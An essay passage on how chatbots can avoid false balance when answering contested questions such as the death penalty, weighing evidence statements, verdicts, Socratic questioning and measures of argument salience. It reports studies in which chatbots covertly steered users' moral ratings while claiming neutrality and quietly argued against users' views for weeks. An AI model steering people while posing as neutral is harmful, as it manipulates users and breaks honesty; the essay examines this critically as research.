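> The best case for keeping the death penalty is that punishment should match the gravity of the crime, and that for a few murders even life in prison is too little. Many supporters also say that executions deter murder, but the research can't show whether they prevent murders, cause them or make no difference. The best case for abolition is that courts sometimes convict innocent people, and an execution can't be undone. There is good evidence of such mistakes, and researchers estimate that about one in 25 people sentenced to death in the United States is innocent. Some opponents add that no government can be trusted with the power to kill its own prisoners. Many also say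 that prison protects the public as well as execution does, but the research can't show that either. Evidence can't settle whether giving the worst murderers what they may deserve is worth the risk of killing innocent people and the danger of letting governments have this power, so you have to decide that yourself.

A reader would infer that deterrence is currently a poor reason to support executions, that wrongful convictions are a real problem, and that the argument from desert doesn't depend on either. She would also learn that one of the abolitionists' claims has the same weakness as the deterrence claim. She may still think the answer leans towards abolition, because its only favorable remark about evidence is on that side. But unlike a reader of the proportional answer, she can see which claims the writer doubts and check them.

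The answer is more than twice as long as the one that gives each side equal space, and someone has to assess the evidence correctly to write it. A mistaken statement about how much weight the arguments deserve could do more harm than no statement, because it sounds like expert advice.

Tillson has an example that shows why a chatbot should volunteer this information. In it, only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns from his doctor that he has lung cancer, probably from smoking, and complains that nobody told him of the danger. "You never asked," says the doctor. Tillson thinks people who know something this important have a duty to spread it. A misunderstanding about deterrence is unlikely to kill a user, but some users vote on the death penalty or sit on juries in capital cases.

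### Do weight statements work?

Journalists have a similar method called weight-of-evidence reporting. The communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody, whom Schmid and colleagues quote, recommends that journalists leave aside the question of what is true, find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies", and report that to their audience.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested the method in three experiments on climate change. According to Northwestern University, participants read statements from people who deny climate change, either alone or paired with arguments from climate scientists. Reading the deniers' statements made participants think that experts agreed less, even when a scientist's view appeared alongside. Whether the denier had any expertise made no difference. Participants who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus showed no such drop, and some of their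 ratings rose.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports a similar result. Falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement on climate change, but explaining beforehand how such articles mislead neutralised the effect. Information about the consensus protected people best. In an earlier experiment, however, misinformation completely cancelled the benefit of consensus information. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because the earlier misinformation explicitly cast doubt on the consensus. If so, a weight statement may do little for a reader who has just read that criminologists can't be trusted.

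In *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies*, Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) also found that telling people how expert opinion is divided can reduce some of the uncertainty from conflicting claims. But in Koehler's experiment on economists' opinions, opposing comments misled even people who had the exact figures. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, he thought that presenting the weight of evidence more vividly might work better. A sentence such as "nearly all economists agree" may help more than a table of percentages because the reader doesn't have to interpret it, but Koehler didn't compare the two.

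Schmid and colleagues tested a general warning in their second and third experiments, which had 390 and 396 participants. Before the television discussion, some participants read a short explanation of false balance, which didn't say whether the discussion would be falsely balanced, and others read a text about data protection. In the second experiment, the explanation reduced the damage to people's attitudes to the vaccine, their confidence in it and their intention to get it. In the third, it reduced the damage to confidence and intention but had no significant effect on general attitudes.

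The warning's effects were small, and a rebuttal from an advocate helped more in the same experiments. Where the warning had a clear effect, the rebuttal's effect was two to seven times as large on the researchers' measure. A weight statement should therefore probably give the reason for its assessment. For example, explaining that the studies didn't compare executions with long prison sentences is more useful than saying "The evidence for deterrence is weak."

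Weight statements seem to change what people think experts believe more than they change people's own opinions. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a message about strong scientific agreement raised average belief in the safety of genetically modified food from 4.02 to 4.37. A similar message about climate change made almost no difference (5.47 for people who read it and 5.44 for people who didn't), possibly because many participants already accepted that humans cause climate change. An experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries found that a message about the climate consensus corrected misperceptions of it by nearly half a standard deviation, but moved people's own beliefs by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The message didn't directly increase support for public action.

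That last result should reassure anyone who worries that a weight statement will make up users' minds for them. People can learn what researchers think about a factual premise and keep their own view of what governments should do. But all these experiments were about science, and none tested a weight statement about a moral premise.

### Premises and conditional conclusions

A chatbot that isn't confident enough to assess an argument can still explain what the argument depends on. It might say that the deterrence argument for the death penalty fails if executions don't prevent murders, but that this wouldn't affect the argument that murderers deserve to die. This shows someone who wants to investigate for herself which facts would matter. It is also hard to object to, since supporters and opponents can agree that an argument depends on a premise without agreeing that the premise is true.

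Stating only the premises each argument depends on makes all the arguments look equally strong, because any valid argument has a true conclusion if its premises are true. A reader who learns that one argument depends on whether punishment deters crime, and another on how often innocent people are convicted, may assume that both premises are matters of opinion. Unless the answer also includes how well the evidence supports each premise, it still creates a false balance, now between the premises.

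An answer can go further by drawing a conditional conclusion about what the user should think if she accepts a moral premise. For example, if she believes that a state must never risk killing innocent people to punish guilty ones more severely, she should oppose the death penalty, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. This helps people who know what they value but not what it implies. It also respects their autonomy, since they supply the moral premise.

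Conditional conclusions can still be wrong, though, because they can rest on false factual premises. "If you care most about saving innocent lives, you should support the death penalty" depends on executions deterring murder, so the chatbot would have to check the evidence before offering it as a counterpart to the previous example. Conditional conclusions can also be true but worthless. If the strong may own the weak, then slavery is permissible, but that isn't a point in favour of slavery.

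Many people accept both sides' moral premises to some degree. Someone may believe that the worst murderers deserve to die and that killing an innocent person is terrible. An answer such as "if you value giving murderers what they deserve, support executions; if you value protecting innocent people, oppose them" doesn't help her decide which belief matters more. The phrase "if you value" may also suggest that moral premises are just preferences, like a taste for coffee or tea. Most philosophers think there is more to morality than that, and an answer about executions shouldn't settle that question through its wording.

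### Giving a verdict

If one side is much better, the clearest way to tell readers is to say so, because then they don't have to infer it from how much space each side gets. On slavery, an answer without a verdict would be misleading. It is harder to know what to do when one side seems stronger but the other is still defensible, and teachers have argued for decades about how to handle such cases.

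In 1967 the British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse began the Humanities Curriculum Project, in which pupils aged 14 to 16 discussed subjects such as war, poverty, and law and order. He wanted teachers to chair these discussions neutrally because, according to Rudduck (1988) in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, he feared that a teacher's authority would give her views too much weight. This neutrality was a procedure for running a discussion and didn't imply that all views were equally good. MacDonald, who directed the project's evaluation, reports in *Safari Profiles* (1975) that the teacher remained responsible for "quality and standards in learning". Critics still accused the project of "ethical relativism", "bourgeois indoctrination" and "dangerous revolution".

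Race was the most controversial subject. The Schools Council, which helped to pay for the project, suppressed the project's collection of materials on race. But the project also ran a cautious trial in six schools to test an earlier researcher's conclusion that teaching about race makes pupils more prejudiced. According to MacDonald, the results did not confirm it. This is modest evidence that a discussion can leave pupils to reach their own conclusions on a subject like race without making them more prejudiced.

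Stenhouse's argument about authority applies even more to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than to a teacher with 15 pupils. But his method is harder to apply to a chatbot. Pupils in the project had evidence collected by the project team and could argue with each other. A chatbot's user is usually alone, and the chatbot both chooses the evidence and chairs the discussion. Even if it doesn't state its opinion, that opinion can affect which evidence it includes.

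In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should be neutral on a moral question only when the arguments are inconclusive. He calls a moral standard justified if there is decisively good reason to accept it, as with keeping promises, and unjustified if there is decisively good reason to reject it, as with the prohibition of homosexual acts. In both cases he favours directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils of the right answer. On eating meat, where he thinks the arguments are inconclusive, he wants the teacher to explain both sides without trying to persuade. Hand calls it "tantamount to deception" to present a settled moral question as a reasonable disagreement.

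Directive teaching needn't involve telling pupils the answer. A mathematics teacher can guide her pupils towards the answer to a problem without announcing it, and Hand thinks a teacher can do the same with a moral question. A chatbot's answer can also be designed to lead users to a verdict it doesn't state, so an answer without a stated verdict isn't necessarily neutral.

Hand doesn't classify capital punishment, but it seems to belong with eating meat among the controversial questions, since a retributivist can make a respectable case for it. His approach would then rule out a verdict. It helps much less when the arguments are unequal, because a question remains controversial until the reasons on one side are decisive. His approach would call for neutral teaching both when a dispute is evenly balanced and when the arguments clearly favour one side without settling the matter, whereas a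 weight statement is meant to report that difference.

Warnick and Smith argued in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014) that the choice between persuasion and neutrality is too rigid. Hand had claimed that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree implies that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. Warnick and Smith replied that pupils needn't take silence that way. If a teacher sets a mathematics problem without giving the answer, pupils conclude that she wants them to find it, not that it has no answer. The reply is convincing for a classroom, where pupils know the teacher's habits. But a chatbot's user may not know why it hasn't given an opinion unless it explains.

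Warnick and Smith proposed "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, and encourages pupils to consider how she might be wrong. A chatbot could similarly say that it finds the case for abolishing the death penalty somewhat stronger because of wrongful convictions, then explain how a retributivist would reply. Users would learn the chatbot's view and some reasons to reject it. But even a gentle recommendation could be mistaken, and it could make public opinion more uniform.

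Tillson objects that teachers who use the soft-directive approach for everything will blur important differences in certainty. They would present the existence of dinosaurs as tentatively as the theory that an asteroid killed them, although the first is much more certain. He would reserve the tentative approach for unsettled questions. A similar rule would suit chatbots, which should sound surer that slavery was wrong than that the death penalty is wrong.

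Any approach that sometimes allows verdicts faces the problem of deciding which questions are settled. Sowey and Lockrobin, who teach philosophy to children, agree with Hand that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination, but worry that in practice teachers will mistake controversial standards for uncontroversial ones. Hand has continued to defend his criterion, most recently in *Revisited* (2025). Chatbots could make the same mistake as teachers, and how reliably they judge moral arguments is a separate question.

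### Is calling an argument weak already a verdict?

A supporter of the death penalty might complain that a chatbot that calls her arguments weak has taken sides, even if it says it is leaving the conclusion to her. If she is right, no answer can avoid false balance without giving a verdict.

Judging one argument doesn't settle the moral question, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The argument "Executions are wrong because no country allows them" fails because several countries do, but executions may still be wrong. A chatbot can point out the mistake without saying whether governments should abolish the death penalty.

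A chatbot commits itself to more when it praises an argument than when it criticizes one. If it says that an argument for abolition is valid and has true premises, it has endorsed abolition. Hedging doesn't entirely avoid this. Suppose a valid argument has four premises, and a chatbot says that each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most four times 5%, or 20%, so the conclusion must be at least 80% likely. A chatbot that gave these figures and claimed to take no position would mislead the user.

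A complete assessment of the arguments can also settle a moral question without stating the answer. Most people believe that a state needs a good reason to kill someone. If every known argument for executions failed, anyone who believes this would conclude that the state should stop executing people, even though executions might still be right for a reason that nobody has thought of.

One reply is that a chatbot should assess only factual premises and validity. In the example with four premises, suppose three are factual and the chatbot leaves the moral one to the user. The chance that at least one of the factual premises is false is at most 15%. If she is certain of the moral premise, the conclusion is at least 85% likely. If she rejects it, the argument gives her no reason to accept the conclusion. The chatbot's assessment is useful to her, but what she should conclude still depends on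 her moral view.

This works well for capital punishment, but it doesn't prevent verdicts on every subject. Nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to give people a harmful treatment that doesn't work, so if a chatbot accurately reports the evidence against conversion therapy, nearly every reader will reach the same verdict. The chatbot should still report it, because readers supply the moral premise themselves, and withholding the evidence to make the question look open would create false balance.

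The restriction also allows some terrible arguments. A defence of slavery based only on the claim that the strong may own the weak can be valid and contain no false factual premise. A chatbot could add a test for consistency and point out that the argument would allow someone stronger to enslave its author. Most people who make the argument would reject that implication, so the chatbot can expose the problem without relying on a moral premise of its own. The test fails only against a fanatic who accepts every implication of his view, and the chatbot has to make a moral judgement to say that he is wrong.

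In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory thinks that even rational persuasion towards a particular conclusion is a problem in the classroom, and wants teachers to direct how pupils reason instead. A chatbot that followed him strictly might comment only on whether arguments are valid. That would be too little, because validity is easy to achieve. Tillson objects that pupils also need facts that they can't discover by reasoning well. He writes that if a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the theory is probably too hard for the class. Similarly, users can't work out what the research on deterrence has found by careful reasoning alone.

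A chatbot that checks only factual premises can still take sides by choosing which ones to check. If it examined the death penalty's deterrent effect but not the claim that prison protects the public equally well, it would give abolitionists an unfair advantage even if every sentence were accurate. Tillson describes how teachers can take sides unintentionally through what he calls "micro-directivity", such as agreeing with one pupil and raising a sceptical eyebrow at another. A chatbot can do the same by writing "however, critics dispute this" after only one side's arguments. It should check comparable premises on both sides by the same standard and report the results even when they count against the side that seems stronger.

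Some premises are partly factual and partly moral. Doctors can assess whether lethal injection causes pain, but whether it is cruel also depends on how much pain a state may inflict and for what purpose. A chatbot that called the premise "executions are cruel" well supported would be presenting a moral opinion as an assessment of evidence. It can avoid this by separating the two parts and assessing only the claim about pain.

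Defenders of fuller assessments might reply that readers can inspect them in a way they can't inspect a verdict. A reader who sees each premise of an argument against capital punishment assessed can find the one she disagrees with, rather than just accepting or rejecting the conclusion. This is a real advantage, but it shows only that a verdict with reasons is better than one without. A company that withholds verdicts because of its chatbot's influence over public opinion should worry at least as much about a persuasive set of assessments.

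Assessing the arguments also doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. The argument that some murderers deserve to die and the argument that innocent people may be executed can both withstand criticism, and people who see merit in both may still disagree about which matters more. A chatbot can say that deterrence lacks support and that wrongful convictions occur, but a user who believes some murderers deserve to die still has to decide whether that justifies the risk of executing innocent people. No substantial argument for slavery withstands criticism, so in that case assessing the arguments settles the question.

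If the user then asks which side is right, the chatbot can truthfully say that it has left the moral question to her, provided it has assessed only the factual premises. If it has also told her which moral premises are true and how much each one matters, it can't say that, and it would be more honest to state the conclusion.

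## Does asking questions instead of stating arguments avoid false balance?

A chatbot could also discuss capital punishment by asking the user what she thinks and why, then helping her test her reasons, instead of setting out the arguments itself. This would avoid presenting two cases side by side, which can suggest that they are equally good. If the user found a weak premise herself, the chatbot wouldn't have to point it out.

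### How Socratic questioning works

The method comes from Plato's early dialogues, in which Socrates questions people who think they know something. In the *Laches*, he asks the general Laches what courage is. Laches says a courageous man stays at his post and doesn't run from the enemy. Socrates reminds him that the Spartans at Plataea retreated, then turned and won. Laches accepts this and suggests that courage is a kind of endurance, but he also thinks courage is always admirable and foolish endurance isn't. The dialogue ends without a definition.

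A questioner who follows this pattern asks someone to state a claim and give reasons for it, tests the claim against a particular case, points out any conflict, and invites the person to revise the claim. The conflict doesn't show which belief is false, a problem that the scholar Gregory Vlastos discussed in the 1980s. Laches, for example, could have kept his first definition of courage and denied that the Spartans were brave.

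In the 1920s the German philosopher Leonard Nelson adapted the Socratic method for teaching groups. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, explain that his followers gave up Socrates' adversarial cross-examination. In their version, a facilitator helps people find the limits of their own understanding by discussing examples from their lives. A chatbot could use either approach, though most users would probably tolerate Nelson's for longer.

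### A Socratic assistant or a moral adviser?

Before chatbots became popular, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a program in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that would work out what a person's own principles imply. They based it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but they didn't assume that one set of values is right for everyone. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic, for example, could choose a version designed by Catholic experts. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the program would respect and even enhance people's moral autonomy.

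Such an adviser would give conclusions of the form "given your values, you should do this". If a user of the Catholic version asked about capital punishment, the adviser would presumably tell her to oppose it, since the Church has taught since 2018 that the death penalty is inadmissible. Earlier Catholic teaching allowed it in some cases, but the adviser would give her no reason to ask which teaching was right.

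Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, make two objections along these lines. The first is that the user of an adviser is too passive, because she only has to accept or reject its recommendation and needn't understand how it follows from her values. If the program stopped working, she might decide no better than before. The second is that the adviser takes her values as fixed. She could choose a different version of the adviser, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many people would. They also point out that Savulescu himself, writing with Hannah Maslen, admitted that such a machine might encourage deference.

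People seem to defer to chatbots to some extent. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people even when it came without an argument. The title of a later article, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), suggests that this deference has limits.

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that asks questions instead. The user gives the first answer and has the final say. In between, the assistant asks why she thinks so, what she means by a word, and whether two of her claims contradict each other. It also checks her facts and logic, tells her about positions in moral philosophy, and warns her if she is too tired or hungry to think well. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued that AI could be better than human teachers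 at improving people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves.

One objection is that better reasoning doesn't make anyone behave better. Lara and Deckers reply that good arguments can change what people care about, and that people may act more readily on a decision they feel is their own. The objection matters less for a question like whether governments should abolish the death penalty, since most users only want to form an opinion on it.

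Their claim that the assistant would have no values built into it is harder to accept. They argue elsewhere in the same article that valuing consistency is itself a moral judgement, yet their assistant would press people to be consistent. Few users would object to that value, but some of the proposed questions are really statements, such as "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" This is a weight statement phrased as a question, and a programmer would need the same evidence to justify it. Another asks the user whether she knows that her value "is not a common value", which nudges her towards majority opinion.

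Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels suggest replacing the single neutral questioner with several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different moral tradition. Users would then know which tradition each question came from, but they would have to talk to more than one AI.

Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than a human adviser, and they count this as an advantage because it would give the assistant's questions more influence. That influence should worry a company that withholds verdicts because its chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people. A Nautilus interview described the Socratic assistant as more promising than advisers that start from a user's values, but said nobody had developed it commercially. Today anyone can get something similar by asking an ordinary chatbot to question them.

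### Two conversations about the death penalty

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that governments should keep the death penalty because it prevents murders. The chatbot asks whether she means that it prevents more murders than life imprisonment would, and she says yes, because people fear death more than prison. It asks what a man planning a murder would have to believe for that fear to stop him. She says he would have to expect to be caught and executed. She admits that he probably expects neither, and that she isn't sure how many murders executions prevent. Finally, the chatbot asks whether she would still support executions if they deterred nobody. She says she would for the worst murderers, because prison is too light a punishment for them.

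She has found the weak premise in her argument without the chatbot telling her that the evidence for deterrence is poor. She has also learned that her view depends mainly on her belief about what murderers deserve. The chatbot can now test that belief, perhaps by asking whether a murderer who tortured his victims deserves torture.

Another user opposes the death penalty because courts convict innocent people. When the chatbot asks why he thinks so, he describes a man who left death row after a DNA test cleared him. The chatbot then poses a similar challenge, asking whether the case shows that courts execute innocent people or that appeals catch mistakes. His premise survives when he replies that the test happened only because a lawyer took an interest years later, so there must be other innocent prisoners whom nobody helped.

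Someone who read both conversations would see that one premise has better support than the other, but each user sees only one conversation. The supporter now knows that she can't rely on deterrence, but she has heard nothing about wrongful convictions, so she can't compare the two sides. The chatbot would also have to ask her about her opponents' arguments.

The result also depends on what people know. If the second user had never heard of an exoneration, his argument would have looked as badly supported as hers. Questioning tests a person's own reasons for a premise, and these may be much weaker than the available evidence. This limitation is serious for factual premises but less so for moral ones, because users can often think of the relevant cases without looking anything up.

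The kind of question matters too. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by the psychologist Philip Fernbach and others, in which people became less sure that they understood a policy, and less extreme about it, after explaining step by step how it would work. Listing reasons for their view didn't have this effect. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried three times to reproduce the effect on extreme views and failed. Still, asking how something works is a good way to expose gaps in a factual premise like deterrence. It doesn't help examine the claim that a murderer deserves to die, which isn't about how anything works. A chatbot that relied on such questions would therefore challenge views based on consequences much more than retributivist ones.

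### What happens when models ask the questions?

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran the most relevant trial. The 1,173 Americans who completed it each discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone first read a short factual introduction. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might argue. Others wrote down their thoughts on the same questions, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Finally, participants discussed the policy in groups of three, without AI.

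The instructions told the chatbot not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's view, imply that one position was more reasonable, or try to make anyone less extreme. It could mention one competing consideration, but could not raise one objection after another.

| After the seven minutes | Questioned by the chatbot | Wrote alone | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
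| Switched between for, against and neutral | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end of the group discussion, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot led more people to reconsider before the discussion, but the other groups caught up once they had talked to each other. The direction of change didn't differ between groups, which is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't steering people. People questioned by the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than the other groups did, though this advantage largely disappeared after the discussion. People who wrote alone ended up with more extreme views than people who watched the video.

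The discussions were also better. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the typical control group on a standard index of how well people justify their claims and respect each other's. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. A language model scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants, reports that an AI that prompted people to state their supporting arguments moderated extreme positions on one kind of gun regulation. The AI moderated them more than reflective writing or an AI that corrected grammar. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested Socratic reflection on 400 people to make them more willing to accept that their beliefs might be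 wrong.

Becoming more moderate or humble is not always an improvement. Someone who firmly believes that slavery was wrong holds an extreme position, and a conversation that made her less sure would not have helped her. If questioning simply moves people towards the middle, it produces the same error as bothsiderism.

It is also unclear whether people learn more from reasons they produce themselves than from reasons they hear. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans either defended their own view of a political issue or argued against it, most of them with a chatbot taking the other side. Those who defended their own view and heard the chatbot's counterarguments moved further towards the opposing position than those who came up with opposing arguments themselves. The second group did become better at taking other people's perspectives over the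 following two weeks, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, Hruschka and Appel (2026) compared a firm chatbot with one that was more accepting and asked questions. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views. Both chatbots gave counterarguments, so these experiments can't show how questions affect views without counterarguments.

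There is therefore little evidence that questioning prevents false balance. These trials measured opinions, attitudes to opponents and the quality of discussion, but not whether people judged the strength of each side's arguments more accurately. The closest result comes from a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and others, which Li and colleagues cite. People judged logic more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions than when it stated them. This suggests that questions can help people notice an invalid step, but someone who follows an argument's logic may still not know whether its statistics are right.

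### Questions that carry a hidden verdict

A chatbot that only asks questions can still argue for one side. For example, "Can you think of a reason to execute someone that would be worth killing an innocent person?" steers the user toward opposing the death penalty. Leading questions can also be harder to dispute than a stated argument, because the user may think she reached the conclusion herself.

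Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this in Hong Kong. Their 53 participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For some of the acts, participants then had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot. Its instructions called it an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but they also told it to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without saying so. It was to ask about things like foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences to make people stricter, and about motives and the pressures of the situation to make them more lenient.

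Of the participants who returned two weeks later, the chatbot had pushed 26 to be stricter and 47 to be more lenient. The first group's average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and was 4.7 at the two-week follow-up. The second group's average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Participants also rated other acts before chatting about harmless topics, and those ratings hardly changed.

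The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give extreme ratings often give milder ones the next time, even without any steering. The researchers ran further comparisons to rule this out, but any thoughtful conversation about the teacher might have had a similar effect, and comparing it with a chat about pets is a poor test of that. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that they hadn't noticed the steering. The experiment still shows how easily a developer can instruct a chatbot to claim neutrality while asking questions that steer people.

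Persuasion researchers treat questioning as one technique among others. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of a chatbot asked reflective questions so that people would talk themselves into a new opinion. Across all versions, people's opinions shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

Facts may be more persuasive than questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies models used to change British adults' political opinions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen without judging,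 worked less well than either. A company that wants its chatbot to have less influence therefore has some reason to prefer questions, although deep canvassing involves more than asking them.

Covert steering may also matter less in everyday use than in a laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and this had little effect on those views. But someone who asks a chatbot whether the death penalty is wrong has raised the subject herself, so her conversation is more like those in Hong Kong.

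### When a question is the wrong reply

A user who asks whether executions deter murder wants to know what researchers have found. Replying "What do you think?" wastes her time, and a chatbot that knows the answer is withholding it, like the doctor who never told his patient that smoking causes cancer. Li and colleagues' chatbot couldn't search the internet, so they had it respond to factual questions by suggesting that users search. That was reasonable in an experiment, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot that can search or was trained on the National Research Council's report.

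Some users will also defend a bad premise confidently. Suppose a supporter of executions says that American courts make mistakes in only 0.027% of convictions, the figure Justice Scalia used. If the chatbot asks where the figure comes from, she names Scalia and sees no problem. More questions won't help unless one explains what is wrong with his calculation, and in that case the chatbot might as well explain it plainly. If it moves on instead, she may take its silence as agreement, and models' tendency to accept a user's framing makes this more likely.

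Questions can mislead about settled matters as well. If a user mentions that slavery was wrong and the chatbot asks for her reasons, she may wonder whether it considers the matter open. A philosophy student would expect the question, but in ordinary conversation people rarely ask for reasons unless they have doubts.

For most users, then, questions work better after an answer than instead of one. The chatbot could state the best arguments and the evidence for their factual premises, then offer to question the user about her own view. Someone preparing for a debate might choose to start with the questions.

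### Putting the same questions to both sides

A chatbot that never asks leading questions can still be biased if it tests one side harder. For example, it might ask supporters of the death penalty for evidence but ask opponents how they came to care about the issue. Users wouldn't notice, because they don't see each other's conversations.

A developer could check for this by giving the chatbot pairs of imaginary users who hold opposite views and are equally well informed and equally confident. The questions to each pair should do the same job:

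| Purpose of the question | To a supporter of the death penalty | To an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | How do you know that executions prevent murders that prison wouldn't? | How do you know that prison protects the public as well as executions do? |
| Test whether the view depends on the facts | Would you still support executions if they deterred nobody? | Would you still oppose executions if courts never made mistakes? |
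| Try a hard case | What if one in 25 people sentenced to death were innocent? | What if each execution saved several innocent people? |

The developer would then compare how often the chatbot asked each side for evidence, how hard it pressed after a poor answer, and whether it offered one side an easy way out. The questions needn't have the same wording, since one that troubles one side may be irrelevant to the other. Somebody still has to judge whether two hard cases are equally hard, and people on each side of the debate could help.

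The two users needn't do equally well. If both face equally searching questions and one gives much worse answers, the arguments for that user's position may be weaker. A developer who softened the questions until both users did equally well would be creating false balance.

The chatbot in Hong Kong might pass this check because it put pressure on strict and lenient people alike. Its fault was a hidden aim of moving everyone towards the middle. A developer could test for that by including some imaginary users with views that deserve confidence, such as that slavery was wrong, and seeing whether the chatbot tries to talk them out of those views.

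## How evenly do current models present the sides?

A single answer about whether governments should abolish capital punishment isn't enough to show whether a chatbot favours a side, but researchers can compare thousands. Some count the arguments in each answer and the words spent on them, or count how many of the views people hold appear in it. Others ask people on both sides whether they approve of the answers, or request essays for opposite views and check that both get the same help. Most of the models they have tested lean towards liberal or libertarian positions on average. None of these methods checks whether the favoured arguments are better, so they can't show whether an answer misleads readers by favouring one side or by treating both evenly.

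### How much emphasis each argument gets

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) use "argument salience" to mean the emphasis an answer gives each argument. They started from lists of arguments that a professional debater had written for 28 debate topics. The capital punishment list has five arguments on each side. The arguments for abolition are that state killing is wrong in principle and that the death penalty harms disadvantaged people, is irreversible, wastes resources and doesn't deter crime. The arguments for keeping the penalty are that executions help victims' families, are acceptable for severe crimes, are proportional, prevent crime and save the state money.

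The researchers asked eight models a neutral question about each topic, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each model answered every question five times at each of six length settings, from a 50-word limit to no limit. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read all the answers and recorded whether each one asserted a given argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Two people checked 200 of these decisions, and Haiku agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

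Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts. It rose with length, but no model averaged more than 58.4%, even with a 1,000-word limit. Much of the difference between models came from how much they wrote. At that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 only 280.

Full coverage wouldn't necessarily be better. The capital punishment list includes claims that executions prevent crime and that they don't, and that they save money and that they waste it. An answer could cover all ten arguments by attributing them to supporters and opponents. If it then explained that one of these claims was false, its score would fall, because dismissed arguments don't count towards coverage.

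Priority refers to which arguments a model keeps when space is short. An argument is "core" for a model if, at every word limit from 50 to 200, at least three of the model's five answers assert it. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments met this standard, depending on the model. The researchers warn that this figure partly reflects a model's consistency between attempts, since an argument it asserts too irregularly can't be core.

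An argument's elaboration is the share of an answer's words devoted to it. In the sentence "Executions deter murder and comfort victims' families," the deterrence argument gets "deter murder" and the argument about families gets "comfort victims' families". "Executions" counts as half a word for each argument, and "and" counts for neither. The sentence therefore gives 2.5 words to deterrence and 3.5 to families, or 2.5% and 3.5% of a 100-word answer.

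Position records which side an answer's first argument supports. Assertion asymmetry measures how much the division of space between the sides changes when arguments the answer dismisses are not counted. Suppose an answer spends 50 words on each side of the death penalty debate, but 20 of the words for abolition describe an argument that the answer then rejects. Excluding those 20 words leaves 50 words for the death penalty and 30 against it.

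One of Grok 4's answers on capital punishment, written under a 200-word limit, raises arguments on both sides, so someone checking only that both appear would call it balanced. But it mentions two of the abolitionists' arguments, that state killing is wrong in principle and that executions don't deter crime, only to dismiss them. The National Research Council's review would support dismissing the deterrence argument if the answer said that nobody has shown that executions don't deter murder, but not if it said that they do deter it.

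### Which way do the answers lean?

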